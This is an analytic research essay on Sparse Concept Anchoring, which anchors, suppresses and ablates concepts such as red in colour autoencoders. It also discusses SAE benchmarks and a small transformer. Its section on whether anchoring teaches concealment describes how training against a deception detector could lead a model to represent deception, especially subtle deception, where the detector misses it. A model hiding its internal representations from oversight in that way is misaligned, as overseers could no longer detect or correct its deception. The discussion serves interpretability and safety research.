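The circle of hues shows why a single direction can be insufficient. A natural code for the hue at angle φ is (cos φ, sin φ, 0, 0), which puts red at (1, 0, 0, 0) and cyan at (−1, 0, 0, 0). Yellow-green, at 90 degrees, and violet, at 270 degrees, are both perpendicular to red. Both have a component of 0 along the red direction, so that direction alone doesn't distinguish them.

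The subspace term deals with this by reserving a plane. Every code on the circle has a subspace loss of 0 for dimensions 1 and 2, so the term doesn't determine the position or order of the hues. A second random label, "vibrant", marks about 108 draws per run, nearly all of them bright and fully saturated colours. In the 2025 experiments this was enough for the hues to form a colour wheel, with the other primary and secondary colours evenly spaced around it, although Fraser had anchored only red to a point. The order presumably came from the similarities between colours, since a small network has to give similar colours similar codes to reconstruct them all.

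That result is less reassuring for concepts whose shape nobody knows than it is for circles. Fraser admits that colour may be unusually well suited to the method, because it has few dimensions and clear distances. For a concept like deception, he suggests reserving more dimensions than it probably needs and letting the network use any number of them. Researchers would still have to search for the concept, but only within those dimensions. He calls this idea speculative. If researchers also clear the spare dimensions with anti-subspace, other concepts can't use them.

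### Whether anchoring teaches concealment

Many people in AI safety object on principle to using a model's internals in its training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's classic statement of the problem, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Suppose a lab has a detector for deceptive thoughts and penalises a model whenever it detects one. The model can lower the penalty by being less deceptive, or by representing deception in a way that the detector misses. In the second case, the detector no longer catches the deception, and the lab may not know it.

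Byrnes thinks the argument is right for language models trained in the straightforward way. He makes an exception for designs in which the detector's output affects the reward but doesn't directly change the part of the system that the detector reads. SCA doesn't qualify, because the gradients of its terms go straight into the activations that people later want to read.

Fraser replies that SCA contains no signal against representing any concept, so it creates no pressure to hide one. It only influences where the network represents red, if it represents red at all. This seems right for the terms that pull representations toward a direction. The penalty in the deception example goes up when the detector fires, whereas the anchor term goes down when a labelled red activates the red direction, so hiding labelled reds from that direction would raise the loss.

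The anti-subspace term is harder to reconcile with the reply. It reaches its maximum of 1 for a pure red exactly on its anchor. The network can lower the term by moving the information about red into other dimensions, and it must keep that information somewhere to keep the reconstruction loss low. So there is a gradient against representing red on the axis where people will look for it. It is also strongest early in training, when, Fraser argues, the arrangements that form are hardest to change later. He writes in his summary of the method that the repulsive terms push even the warm colours off the red axis.

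Some points support Fraser's view. The term treats every colour alike, including red, and it has almost disappeared by the middle of training, when the anchor has been dominant for several hundred steps. In the best isolated network, deleting the dimension afterwards destroyed the reconstruction of red, so any copy left elsewhere was of little use to the decoder. It also matters which repulsive term does most of the early clearing. The paper says it is anti-subspace, but a note in Fraser's later summary says it is anti-anchor. In these networks, anti-anchor pushes colours away from red's opposite, so it does not act on red itself.

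Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a more general reason for optimism in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so an intervention is fairly safe if the network has an acceptable alternative to breaking it. A colour autoencoder can reconstruct red just as well from dimension 1 as from anywhere else, so encoding red elsewhere would do little to improve reconstruction. Nanda is more worried about detectors that researchers keep retraining as the model changes, because this seems likely to produce a model that no detector of that kind can read. SCA involves no such retraining, because its direction is fixed. He stresses that these are guesses and that nobody yet knows how much using model internals in training damages interpretability tools, which is his main reason for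 wanting more research.

Missing labels could be a bigger problem in language than in colour. The anchor doesn't pull on an unlabelled example of the concept, but the anti-subspace term still pushes it away. This does little harm with colours, because labelled and unlabelled draws of pure red are identical and the network has to give them the same code. Labels for deception would miss some kinds more than others, probably the subtle ones most. A network could then learn to put obvious deception on the axis and subtle deception somewhere else, which is the kind of concealment critics fear. This could first be tested in the colour autoencoder by withholding labels from, say, all pinkish reds and comparing where they end up with and without the anti-subspace term.

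## Suppressing and deleting an anchored concept in an autoencoder

Once red was anchored, Fraser and Wielopolski removed it in two ways. Suppression changes the code while the network runs and is reversible. Weight ablation permanently changes the network's weights. Both erase the part of the code that lies along red's axis, but they treat the length of the code differently, which affects how predictable the result is.

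### Suppression

As before, ẑ is a colour's scaled code and v is red's anchor direction. Their dot product, a = ẑ · v, is the colour's alignment with red. The paper's main equation for suppression subtracts the part of the code that lies along v:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v) v

The code (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.6, 0, 0), which has length 0.6. In general the new length is √(1 − a²), where a is the removed component, and the code is not rescaled to length 1. The decoder therefore receives codes from inside the sphere, although it was trained only on codes on the surface.

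A colour exactly on the anchor becomes the zero vector. The decoder's first layer then outputs only its biases (the constants it adds to every input), so the decoder produces one default colour. Fraser and Wielopolski assume that this default is mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). They measure damage by the mean squared error (MSE) over the three colour channels, which for pure red, (1, 0, 0), gives

MSE = ⅓ [(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = 1/4

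Training doesn't force the default to be grey. The error would be 1/3 if the default were black, but only 1/12 if it were a dark red (0.5, 0, 0).

### Weight ablation

To delete dimension d, Fraser and Wielopolski set three groups of weights to zero:

W_f[d, :] = 0,  b_f[d] = 0,  W_g[:, d] = 0

The first two are the weights and bias with which the encoder writes that dimension. The third is the column of weights with which the decoder reads it. Normalization happens between the writing and the reading, so the network stretches whatever remains back to length 1. The code (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) turns into (0, 0.6, 0, 0) and then into (0, 1, 0, 0). (Zeroing only the decoder's column would skip this step and amount to a permanent version of the suppression equation.)

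After ablation the code still lies on the surface of the sphere, so the decoder treats it as some other colour. If that colour is random, with each channel uniform between 0 and 1, the expected error for red is

E[MSE] = ⅓ E[(1 − r)² + g² + b²] = ⅓ (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = 1/3

This is an average over many random colours. The error for a single colour has a standard deviation of 0.17, so a network's error could easily be 0.2 or 0.5 without contradicting the assumption.

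One can also prune the dimension, which means removing it from the network. Both methods gave the same errors to nine decimal places in *Experiment 2.9.1*, one of the notebooks behind the paper.

### What each colour lost

The table shows how much the error rose for vivid colours in the anchored network and in the isolated one, which has the extra repulsive terms. Errors before the interventions were close to zero. The figures come from *Experiment 2.9.1* and, for the anchored network, from *Experiment 2.4.1*.

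| Colour | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, ablation | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
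| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Purple | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Black, white and the greys changed by less than 0.003 in every column. The paper's table lists only red, lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white. Suppression damages only red among these, so it looks more selective in the paper than in the notebooks. In the anchored network, suppression damages orange and pink more than half as much as red. Yellow's 0.046 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.21 per channel, or 55 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people would notice.

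Fraser regards graded damage as the right behaviour, because orange is partly red. That seems reasonable for orange but is less clear for yellow. With a dangerous capability, somebody would have to decide how much damage to related capabilities to accept.

Ablating the anchored network also destroys cyan, which is at the far end of red's axis, and degrades teal and azure, which are on either side of cyan.

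A third intervention in *Experiment 2.4.1* helps to show why. Repulsion rotates a code away from red along the surface of the sphere:

ẑ′ = m v + √(1 − m²) u

Here u is the unit vector perpendicular to v in the plane containing v and ẑ, and m is the code's target alignment. The notebook moved every code within 90 degrees of red to 89 degrees and left the others alone. This sent warm colours to almost the same places as ablation did, with nearly the same errors (0.135 for orange, against 0.137 with ablation). Cyan was unharmed, so the damage ablation does to it comes from deleting both ends of the axis, not from staying on the sphere.

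The repulsion result also makes the agreement with 1/3 less impressive. In the anchored network, red's total error was 1/3 to seven decimal places after both repulsion and ablation. An average over random colours would not be that exact in one network. The evaluation clips each output channel to the range from 0 to 1, so red probably came out as pure black, yellow or magenta, which each differ from red by 1 in a single channel.

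In *Experiment 2.8*, Fraser tried to protect cyan by pushing colours away from red's opposite. The push worked, but *Experiment 2.9* reports that the ablation then removed far more than red. Fraser suspected that the network was too small to satisfy all the constraints, and added a fifth dimension to the code and more layers to the encoder and decoder. The final isolated network uses the larger code and two repulsive terms, and the ablation damages red and its neighbours but spares cyan. Because the anchored and isolated networks differ in both size and loss terms, comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributed.

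Suppression works without the label for vivid colours. Fraser and Wielopolski repeated the experiment with only red anchored. Suppression raised red's error by 0.23 and did not raise cyan's, while ablation raised red's by 0.33 and cyan's by 0.25.

### Why cyan survives suppression

The suppression equation above doesn't predict the zero for cyan. If cyan lies exactly opposite red, its alignment is −1, so subtracting −1 times v adds v and gives the zero vector. Cyan would therefore be lost along with red.

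The paper's appendix gives a more general formula:

ẑ′ = ẑ − h(α) (ẑ · v) v,  α = max(0, ẑ · v)

The function h sets the strength of the suppression. Colours on the far side of the sphere have α = 0, so the formula does not change them if h(0) = 0. According to the appendix, the main experiments use h(α) = α, which "completely nullifies the aligned component". That is true only at α = 1. A colour with alignment 0.5 would keep half of its aligned component, or 0.25.

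The code differs from both descriptions. *Experiment 2.1*, where Fraser developed the interventions, clamps the alignment to the range from 0 to 1 before calculating the strength. *Experiment 2.4.1* sets the threshold at 90 degrees and the strength to a constant 1, so it removes the whole aligned part when the alignment is positive and nothing when it is negative.

| Version | Alignment left, starting at 1 | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at −1 |
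|---|---|---|---|
| Main equation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appendix, h(α) = α | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Settings in the notebook | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Implementing the main equation as printed will probably damage cyan. The one-sided rule is sensible, but it is part of the intervention, so the preservation of cyan is weak evidence of how well training separated cyan from red.

The same code allows gentler suppression, though the main results don't use it. With a threshold of 60 degrees, full strength at the anchor and a squared falloff, a colour with alignment 0.75 would lose only a quarter of its aligned part, and colours more than 60 degrees from red would lose nothing. This might spare yellow but leave more of the reddish colours intact.

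### Why the error should grow with the square of similarity

Fraser and Wielopolski expected the damage from suppression to grow with the square of a colour's similarity to red. Their argument has four steps.

1. Suppression moves the code by −a v. Since v has length 1, the code moves a distance of |a|.
2. If the decoder is roughly linear in that region, the output moves by −a J v. J is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output channel for a small change in each entry of the code.
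3. The error is the average squared change over three channels, so MSE ≈ a² ‖J v‖² / 3. If J is about the same for every colour, everything except a² is a constant.
4. If colours that look similar to red also have codes that point toward red, one can replace a with a measure of visible similarity. The error is then proportional to similarity squared.

The first step follows from geometry. The second rests on the empirical assumption that the decoder is locally linear, and the fourth on the empirical assumption that similarity in colour matches alignment in the code. The second step's assumption is quite demanding, because removing pure red moves its code from the surface of the sphere to the centre, and the decoder has to be linear over that whole distance. The fourth step also needs the one-sided rule, because the paper equates similarity with the absolute value of the alignment, which would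 give cyan a similarity of 1, whereas its colour measure gives cyan 0.

That measure uses hue, saturation and brightness. With pure red as the target, the paper's formula simplifies to

sim = s b [r h + (1 − r)],  r = (1 + s b) / 2,  h = max(0, 1 − δ/90°)

where s is saturation, b is brightness and δ is the distance in hue. Hue counts for less in dull or dark colours, where it is hard to see. For the most vivid colours, s = b = r = 1 and the similarity is simply h. Orange is 30 degrees from red, so its similarity is 2/3 and its square is 0.44. Yellow is 60 degrees away, which gives 1/3 and 0.11.

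In the anchored network, the error from suppression was 54% as large for orange as for red, and 16% as large for yellow. Both figures are higher than the square law's predictions of 44% and 11%, but the order and general shape match. Across all the test colours, squared similarity explained 99% of the variation in error (R² = 0.99).

Fraser and Wielopolski use this R² to measure selectivity. It is high when the error follows similarity to red and lower when there is damage elsewhere, as in the anchored network's ablation, where it was 0.37. But it doesn't depend on the size of the error. An intervention that did a tenth of the damage to every colour would get the same score, so red's error has to be checked as well.

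A high R² also tests the two assumptions only in combination. If alignment grew with the square root of similarity and the error with the fourth power of alignment, the errors would still follow the square of similarity, although the explanation would be wrong. Measuring the alignments and plotting the error against them would test each assumption separately. The follow-up project describes the published result as scaling with cos²θ, the square of the alignment, but the R² of 0.99 comes from the colour measure.

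### What renormalizing does to the geometry

Fraser and Wielopolski found that the error for ablation followed the cube of similarity (R² = 0.98 in the isolated network). They suggest that normalization is responsible but don't derive the exponent. The following derivation is not in the paper.

Write the code as its red part plus the rest, ẑ = a v + √(1 − a²) u, where u is a unit vector at right angles to v. Ablation removes a v, and normalization stretches the remainder to u. The squared distance between the old and new codes is

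‖ẑ − u‖² = a² + (√(1 − a²) − 1)² = 2 − 2√(1 − a²)

For suppression, the squared distance is a². The table compares this with the figure for ablation, which is also shown divided by its limit of 2 so that readers can compare its shape with a cube.

| Alignment a | Suppression, a² | Ablation, 2 − 2√(1 − a²) | Ablation divided by 2 | a³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
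| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two interventions move the code by almost the same distance for colours far from red, but ablation moves it further for colours close to red. Under the same two assumptions about the decoder and the alignments, the error would grow quadratically at first and then more steeply, which looks much like cubic growth over the middle of the range. The geometry may well explain the cubic fit, although it doesn't produce exactly cubic growth.

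The data can't determine the exponent. Repulsion in the anchored network moved warm colours almost exactly as ablation did, and the errors from repulsion had an R² of 0.98 with the square of similarity.

The formula gives how far ablation moves a code, but not where the code ends up. At a = 1, the code is exactly on the anchor, and removing its red part leaves the zero vector, which can't be rescaled to unit length, so the result is undefined. When a is just below 1, the small part that remains determines where the code ends up. For example, two reds with the codes (0.9998, 0.02, 0, 0, 0) and (0.9998, −0.02, 0, 0, 0) are 0.04 apart, and the decoder probably gives them nearly the same colour. Ablation sends them to (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0, 0), on opposite sides of the sphere.

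Suppression doesn't have this problem. It sends both codes close to the zero vector, so they decode to nearly the same default colour.

### Deleting hue

Fraser and Wielopolski also deleted a concept that occupies a plane. They trained a network with a four-dimensional code using only one concept term, which pulled vivid colours into dimensions 1 and 2 but did not anchor red to a point. They then zeroed both dimensions, either in the code or in the weights.

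| Colour | Suppression | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Lime | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Cyan | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Purple | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As intended, the network could still reproduce greys but not colours. Red, green and blue came out darker, while yellow, cyan and magenta came out brighter. Fraser and Wielopolski attribute this to the shape of the colour cube, in which the greys lie on a line from black to white. Pure red is nearer the black end and cyan is nearer the white end, so collapsing a colour onto the line also changes its brightness.

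By the same geometry, the grey closest to pure red is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which gives an error of 2/9, or about 0.22. Suppressed red had an error of only 0.18, so the decoder's output must have had a reddish tint. The tint could come from a slightly warm default colour rather than from red's hue remaining in the code. Such a default would lower red's error and raise cyan's. Consistent with this, cyan's error was 0.26, above the minimum of 0.22 that a grey can achieve for either colour.

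### Are the side effects bounded?

The summary post *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* tells frontier labs that SCA is one of the few techniques whose side effects are "bounded analytically from geometry". The *SCA2* project page calls it the only method of placing concepts during training with this property. If that were right, it would be a major advantage, since a lab could know the side effects of removing a capability before removing it.

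Part of the claim holds exactly. Neither intervention affects an input whose code has no component along v, whatever the decoder does. For any other input, the code's alignment with v determines how far the code moves. A lab could measure these alignments on ordinary data and calculate the movements without running either intervention.

However, the alignments have no analytic limit. SCA's repulsive terms are penalties, so training can leave an unrelated concept partly on the axis if this helps the main task. The distance moved in the code also doesn't determine the change in the output, because a small movement in the code might change the decoder's output a lot. Bounding the change in output would require a number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the code. The change from suppression would then have an MSE of at most L²a²/3, and the change from ablation at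 most L²(2 − 2√(1 − a²))/3. One could calculate a value of L from the decoder's weights, but Fraser and Wielopolski don't give one, and for a deep network it might be too large to be useful.

The values 1/4 and 1/3, which the paper calls bounds, are predictions of the error for red based on an assumed output. The measured errors fall on both sides of them. Suppression gave 0.284 in the anchored network and 0.213 in the isolated one, and ablation gave 0.343 in the isolated one. The largest possible error for red is 1, which would occur if it decoded to cyan. The predictions also describe only the damage to red, so even if they were exact, they would not limit the damage to anything else.

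So far, SCA gives good predictions of which inputs an intervention will affect. A lab can use these predictions to decide where to look for damage.

### Sixty seeds and a chosen destination

The results for each network come from one of 60 training runs that differed only in their random seed. Fraser and Wielopolski first found the runs that no other run beat on selectivity, reconstruction and placement together, then chose the most selective of these. No other run can beat the most selective one on all three measures, so the first step does not affect the choice, and the published figures describe the most selective of the 60 runs.

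| Selectivity (R²) | Selected run | Mean and standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchored network | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Ablation, isolated network | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 |

Suppression worked well with every seed. Ablation usually worked, but in the worst run the damage was almost unrelated to redness. Researchers can train 60 colour autoencoders and keep the best one, but a lab cannot do this with large language models.

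Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the spread to normalization redistributing what is left after ablation. This is plausible because pure red sits very near the anchor, so where it goes depends on a small remainder that little in training constrains and that can differ from seed to seed. But the two rows also compare different networks, and the isolated one was less reliable even before any intervention, with a worst reconstruction error of 0.0023, compared with 0.0001 for the anchored network. Scoring both interventions on the same 60 networks would show how much of the spread comes from ablation.

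As a remedy, the paper suggested replacing the removed part with a chosen constant instead of leaving the destination to chance. Fraser tried something similar in 2026 after rebuilding the isolated experiment for the transformer project. In a July update on Manifund, he reported that redirecting deleted concepts to a defined target had solved the problem of variance between seeds. The update gives no figures, so it is unclear how far the variance fell or whether the worst seeds recovered fully.

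Redirection should help. A simple version adds the red entry of the code to another dimension before normalizing, instead of discarding it. With the third axis as the target, the two nearly identical reds from the earlier example go to (0, 0.02, 0.9998, 0, 0) and (0, −0.02, 0.9998, 0, 0). They stay 0.04 apart, and a red exactly on the anchor now has a defined code too. The target could also be the code for mid-grey, provided it lies off red's axis. Pure red would then decode to mid-grey because the decoder had learned that code in training, and the predicted error of 1/4 would no longer depend on a guess about the decoder's default colour.

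## Why autoencoders are used as a testbed

Deleting red from a colour autoencoder has no practical use in itself, so the experiments matter only if they help with larger networks. The anchored network has 263 weights and biases and the isolated one has 408, going by the layer sizes that Fraser and Wielopolski give, while the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million. The argument that the experiments do help starts from four advantages of working with colours: researchers know the true concept structure, can see the geometry, can do many runs, and can attribute a failure to the method. It then assumes that what holds in the autoencoder is informative about transformers, which is the weakest part of the argument.

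### A known answer

Redness in the colour network is a function of three input numbers, so researchers can calculate how red each input is and check whether the damage from an intervention is proportional to redness. Deception has no such formula, and people often disagree about what to label as deceptive.

Even with colours, where the inputs are known exactly, how similar two inputs should count as is partly a choice. Fraser and Wielopolski call their similarity measure heuristic. A plausible alternative is the squared cosine similarity between two colours' red, green and blue values. This gives a similarity to red of 0.80 for orange and 0.50 for yellow, whereas their measure gives 0.44 and 0.11. Suppression in the anchored network damaged orange 54% as much as red and yellow 16% as much, which fits their measure much better than the alternative.

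### Pictures and repeat runs

A four-dimensional code has six pairs of axes, so six two-dimensional plots show nearly everything. Red is anchored to an axis, so researchers don't have to search for the right projection. This helps when developing a method, but larger models soon have too many pairs to plot. A 64-dimensional model has 2,016 pairs of axes, and a 768-dimensional one has 294,528. Anchoring still tells researchers which axis to plot first, but that plot won't show a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

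Training an autoencoder takes little compute, so Fraser and Wielopolski could run 60 seeds per experiment and discover how much the effect of ablation varied between them. That would be very expensive with language models. Zhao, Lu and colleagues needed eight accelerators for about 16 hours to train each 1.2-billion-parameter model for *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), so 60 seeds of one model would occupy those machines for 40 days. However, the 60 colour networks only show how much tiny networks vary, and transformers could vary more or less.

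### Blaming the method

According to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the autoencoder removes everything except the geometry, so researchers can study the method by itself. The *SCA2* page gives a similar reason for staying with colours when moving to a transformer: if anchoring failed in a language model, the cause could be the method or anything else that can go wrong in training one.

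This is probably the best argument for using a toy model, but a toy model can fail for reasons specific to it. Fraser attributed one failed ablation to the network being too small and enlarged it. That was reasonable, but it shows that a failure in the autoencoder doesn't automatically count against the method.

Successes are harder to interpret. If red can be removed cleanly, anchoring may have made this possible, or the network may have been so simple that removal was easy anyway.

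### What a transformer adds

The method might carry over to transformers for three reasons. SCA's loss terms need only labels and vectors of length 1, so they aren't specific to colour or copying. Fraser and Wielopolski point to nGPT, a transformer design that keeps its vectors at length 1 and reportedly trains 4 to 20 times faster as a result. Suppression also moves a vector by an amount equal to its alignment with the anchor, regardless of the number of dimensions.

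The other findings depend more on the colour network itself. All its information passes through one anchored layer of four or five dimensions, its inputs have no sequence, and its task is to copy them. Each feature that a transformer adds could prevent a different finding from transferring.

| A transformer adds | Autoencoder finding at risk | What an experiment would show if the finding fails |
|---|---|---|
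| Many layers | Removing red in one place removes it from the output | After suppression at one layer, later layers contain red again and the model still answers questions about it |
| Token positions | A few noisy labels are enough | With labels on whole sequences, unrelated tokens also move toward the anchor |
| Attention | Suppressing red's own code is enough | Suppression at red's own token works in early layers but not after attention has copied red elsewhere |
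| More dimensions | Deleting red's axis leaves no usable copy | Wider models keep more of their ability with red after the deletion |
| A prediction task | Damage grows with the square of similarity | Accuracy barely changes for weakly aligned inputs, then drops sharply |

The colour decoder receives only the code. In a transformer, later layers read a running sum of earlier layers' outputs, and one of them could reconstruct red from information the intervention did not remove. Fraser and Wielopolski list this kind of bypass as an open problem.

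The effects of suppressing red at every layer may be hard to predict. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe the residual stream's activations as strongly coupled across layers. They warn that replacing several layers at once with SAE reconstructions can cause interactions that single-layer tests don't predict. The damage measured one layer at a time may therefore not add up to the damage from intervening on all layers at once.

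The result about noisy labels also covers a narrow case, because nearly all the imprecise labels in the colour network go to colours that resemble red. For language, Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling passages and pulling weakly on every token, so "the" would get the same pull as the words that carry the concept. A transformer's vector for "the" depends on the words before it, so the model could learn to move that vector toward the anchor only in passages about the concept. In that case, the pull would not average out, even though "the" mostly appears in unlabelled passages.

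Extra dimensions could help or hurt. The average squared similarity between a random direction and a fixed one is 1/n in n dimensions, so a typical similarity is about 0.5 in four dimensions, 0.125 in 64 and 0.036 in 768. Deleting an axis should therefore damage unrelated concepts less in higher dimensions, and the damage to cyan might disappear even without repulsive terms.

A wide model has much more room for a second copy of red than these small autoencoders do. A normalized four-dimensional code has three degrees of freedom, as many as a colour has. Deleting one dimension leaves two, and no smooth encoder can keep all colours apart with two. The deletion therefore had to damage something in the anchored network, however it was trained. The isolated network is better evidence because it has a fifth dimension. The four dimensions left after deletion could in principle hold every colour,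 yet red was still lost.

Moving from reconstruction to token prediction changes how damage shows up. Suppose the correct token's score is 4 higher than that of its only serious rival, and suppression reduces this lead by 6 times the input's alignment with the anchor. At alignments of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the lead falls to 2, 0 and −2, and the correct token's probability falls from 98% to 88%, 50% and 12%. Accuracy would not change at an alignment of 1/3, even though the probability falls by ten points. Researchers looking for a square law in a transformer will therefore need to measure more than accuracy.

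Several of these risks could be tested without a transformer, by widening the colour network's code to 64 dimensions, adding a connection that bypasses the anchored layer, or training the network to predict a mixture of two colours. Each experiment would take little compute and change one thing. Fraser has instead gone straight to a small transformer, where anchoring has worked but removal is untested. If removal fails there, it will be hard to tell which difference from the colour network was responsible.

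### Sparse autoencoders are a different case

SAEs are convenient because the host transformer stays frozen and only a comparatively small network needs training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in about 12 hours each on a single GPU. Researchers test the features on the host itself, so they don't have to assume that one architecture resembles another. AlignSAE, for example, used a real GPT-2 as its host, although the people in its data were invented. However, nobody knows the host's true features, so an SAE can score well without having found them.

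Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions or firing patterns were largely random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on classifying concepts with a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing the host model's answers. One version was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, so each could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to its starting point, which is enough to learn something. Still, such small gaps give reason to doubt the tests.

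One way around the problem is to build artificial activations from known features. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, every type explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The best recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

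*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including features that occur together and features that appear only alongside a more general one. The best SAE features reached an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the true features they matched, while classifiers trained with labels reached 0.974. The best type of SAE was the Matryoshka SAE, which was among the three poor performers in Korznikov and colleagues' test. The two tests measure different things, because Korznikov and colleagues counted every true feature, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used SAEs with only 4,096 features and scored each SAE feature against its closest true feature, so true features that no SAE feature resembled didn't lower the score.

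Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the artificial data are easier than real activations in every way that matters. They acknowledge that nobody knows realistic values for the number of features or how much they overlap, so an SAE might fail because the benchmark's features overlap more than those in real activations do.

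The better argument for the benchmark is that it reproduces behaviour already seen in SAEs on language models. For example, in both settings Matryoshka SAEs learn better features than other types of SAE, despite worse reconstruction. The colour autoencoder could not be checked this way, because there were no transformer results on SCA for it to reproduce.

Artificial activations also can't show whether a feature controls anything, because there is no model behind them to steer. For this reason, when Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, he could not check RAVEL, which measures whether changing SAE features changes a model's answers as intended.

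Chanin found problems with another test of selectivity, Targeted Probe Perturbation. The test deletes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether that classifier loses more accuracy than the others. When it deleted 500 features, SAEs on Gemma 2 2B scored worse the longer they had trained, so a researcher relying on that score would prefer an untrained SAE.

### How often results survive a larger scale

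Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on how results change with scale. They tested 19 modifications to the transformer, such as replacing softmax in attention. (They report 20 because they count the unmodified baseline.) They trained all the models on the same data with the same settings, and mainly measured average accuracy on 12 standard tests.

At 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice its variation between seeds. Only two passed a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

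The team tried 12 modifications at 3 billion parameters. Three failed to train, and the other nine had effects in the same direction as at 1.2 billion, with seven above the baseline and two below. But the order of the seven changed, and the best modification at 1.2 billion came sixth at 3 billion. Seven modifications are too few to say much about rankings, and all the comparisons at 3 billion used a single baseline run.

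If SCA behaves similarly, an anchor that pulls red toward its axis in a small network should usually do so in a larger one, but precise results such as an R² of 0.99 may not carry over. Training could also become unstable at an untested size. Checking only that an anchored model's loss is close to normal could miss a drop in accuracy, since two modifications raised the loss by just 2–3% but cut accuracy by 6 and 16 percentage points.

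SCA might transfer more easily than these modifications did. Most of them were meant to improve performance slightly, and small gains are easily lost in noise, whereas SCA aims for a large, direct effect on the activations. Zhao and colleagues also didn't tune the settings for each modification, as Fraser presumably would for SCA. But their test only went from one transformer to another 2.5 times as large, while SCA would have to go from 408 parameters to 1.2 billion, about three million times as many, and to a different architecture and task.

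Evidence from a different method is more encouraging. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the company's recipe for training interpretable models kept working across three orders of magnitude of compute, and that the models' representations matched human concepts better as scale increased. This is a company's account of its own method, and because the method started with language models, the results provide little evidence about whether a colour autoencoder can predict how language models behave.

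### When to move to language

In a comment on Manifund, Jesse Hoogland worried about spending too long on toy systems. He usually likes starting with them, but he also saw a risk of then moving to large language models too early. He urged Fraser to spend more time on the third milestone in the original Manifund listing (small transformers), even if that meant dropping the fourth (abstract concepts in language models). He was also wary of going straight to something like deception and asked what simpler interventions Fraser could demonstrate first.

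Fraser agreed about focusing on small transformers. He said his colour-mixing transformer is technically a language model, but that he was keeping it away from natural language so he could interpret a failure. The next stage would be to train a small model on natural language and try sentiment, formality and refusal before any safety target. A later stage would be to add anchors to an existing model.

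This answers the worry about deception better than the worry about delay. The colour-mixing stage began in mid-July 2026 and the full plan allows about six months for it, so work on natural language would not start until early 2027. Fraser seems to have noticed this, since he ended by asking whether Hoogland had meant that work on natural language should start sooner.

His reason for waiting also applies mainly to failures. If someone anchored sentiment in a small language model and could then suppress it cleanly, the result would be informative despite the complications of language. The chance of such a result might alone justify a rough early trial, even if a failure would teach very little.

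## Anchoring a concept in a small transformer

Fraser's transformer completes equations in a small artificial language. In a typical line, "red + blue = purple", the model has to predict the last colour. Mixing appears to average the red, green and blue values separately. In one early trial, a model completed "orange + #2c7" with "#9a4", where each code gives the three values as digits from 0 to f (15). If orange is #f80, the averages are 8.5, 10 and 3.5, which round to 9, a and 4.

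The colour autoencoder had to copy a single input. Mixing requires two colours at different token positions, so the transformer has to use attention to combine them. Fraser can also withhold some pairs of colours from training to check whether the model has learned to mix or has only memorised answers.

### The model

The model has four layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. It is a simplified version of the design in *nGPT* (2024). Instead of adding each block's output to the residual stream, the network treats that output as a point on the sphere, moves the current vector h part of the way toward it and rescales the result to length 1:

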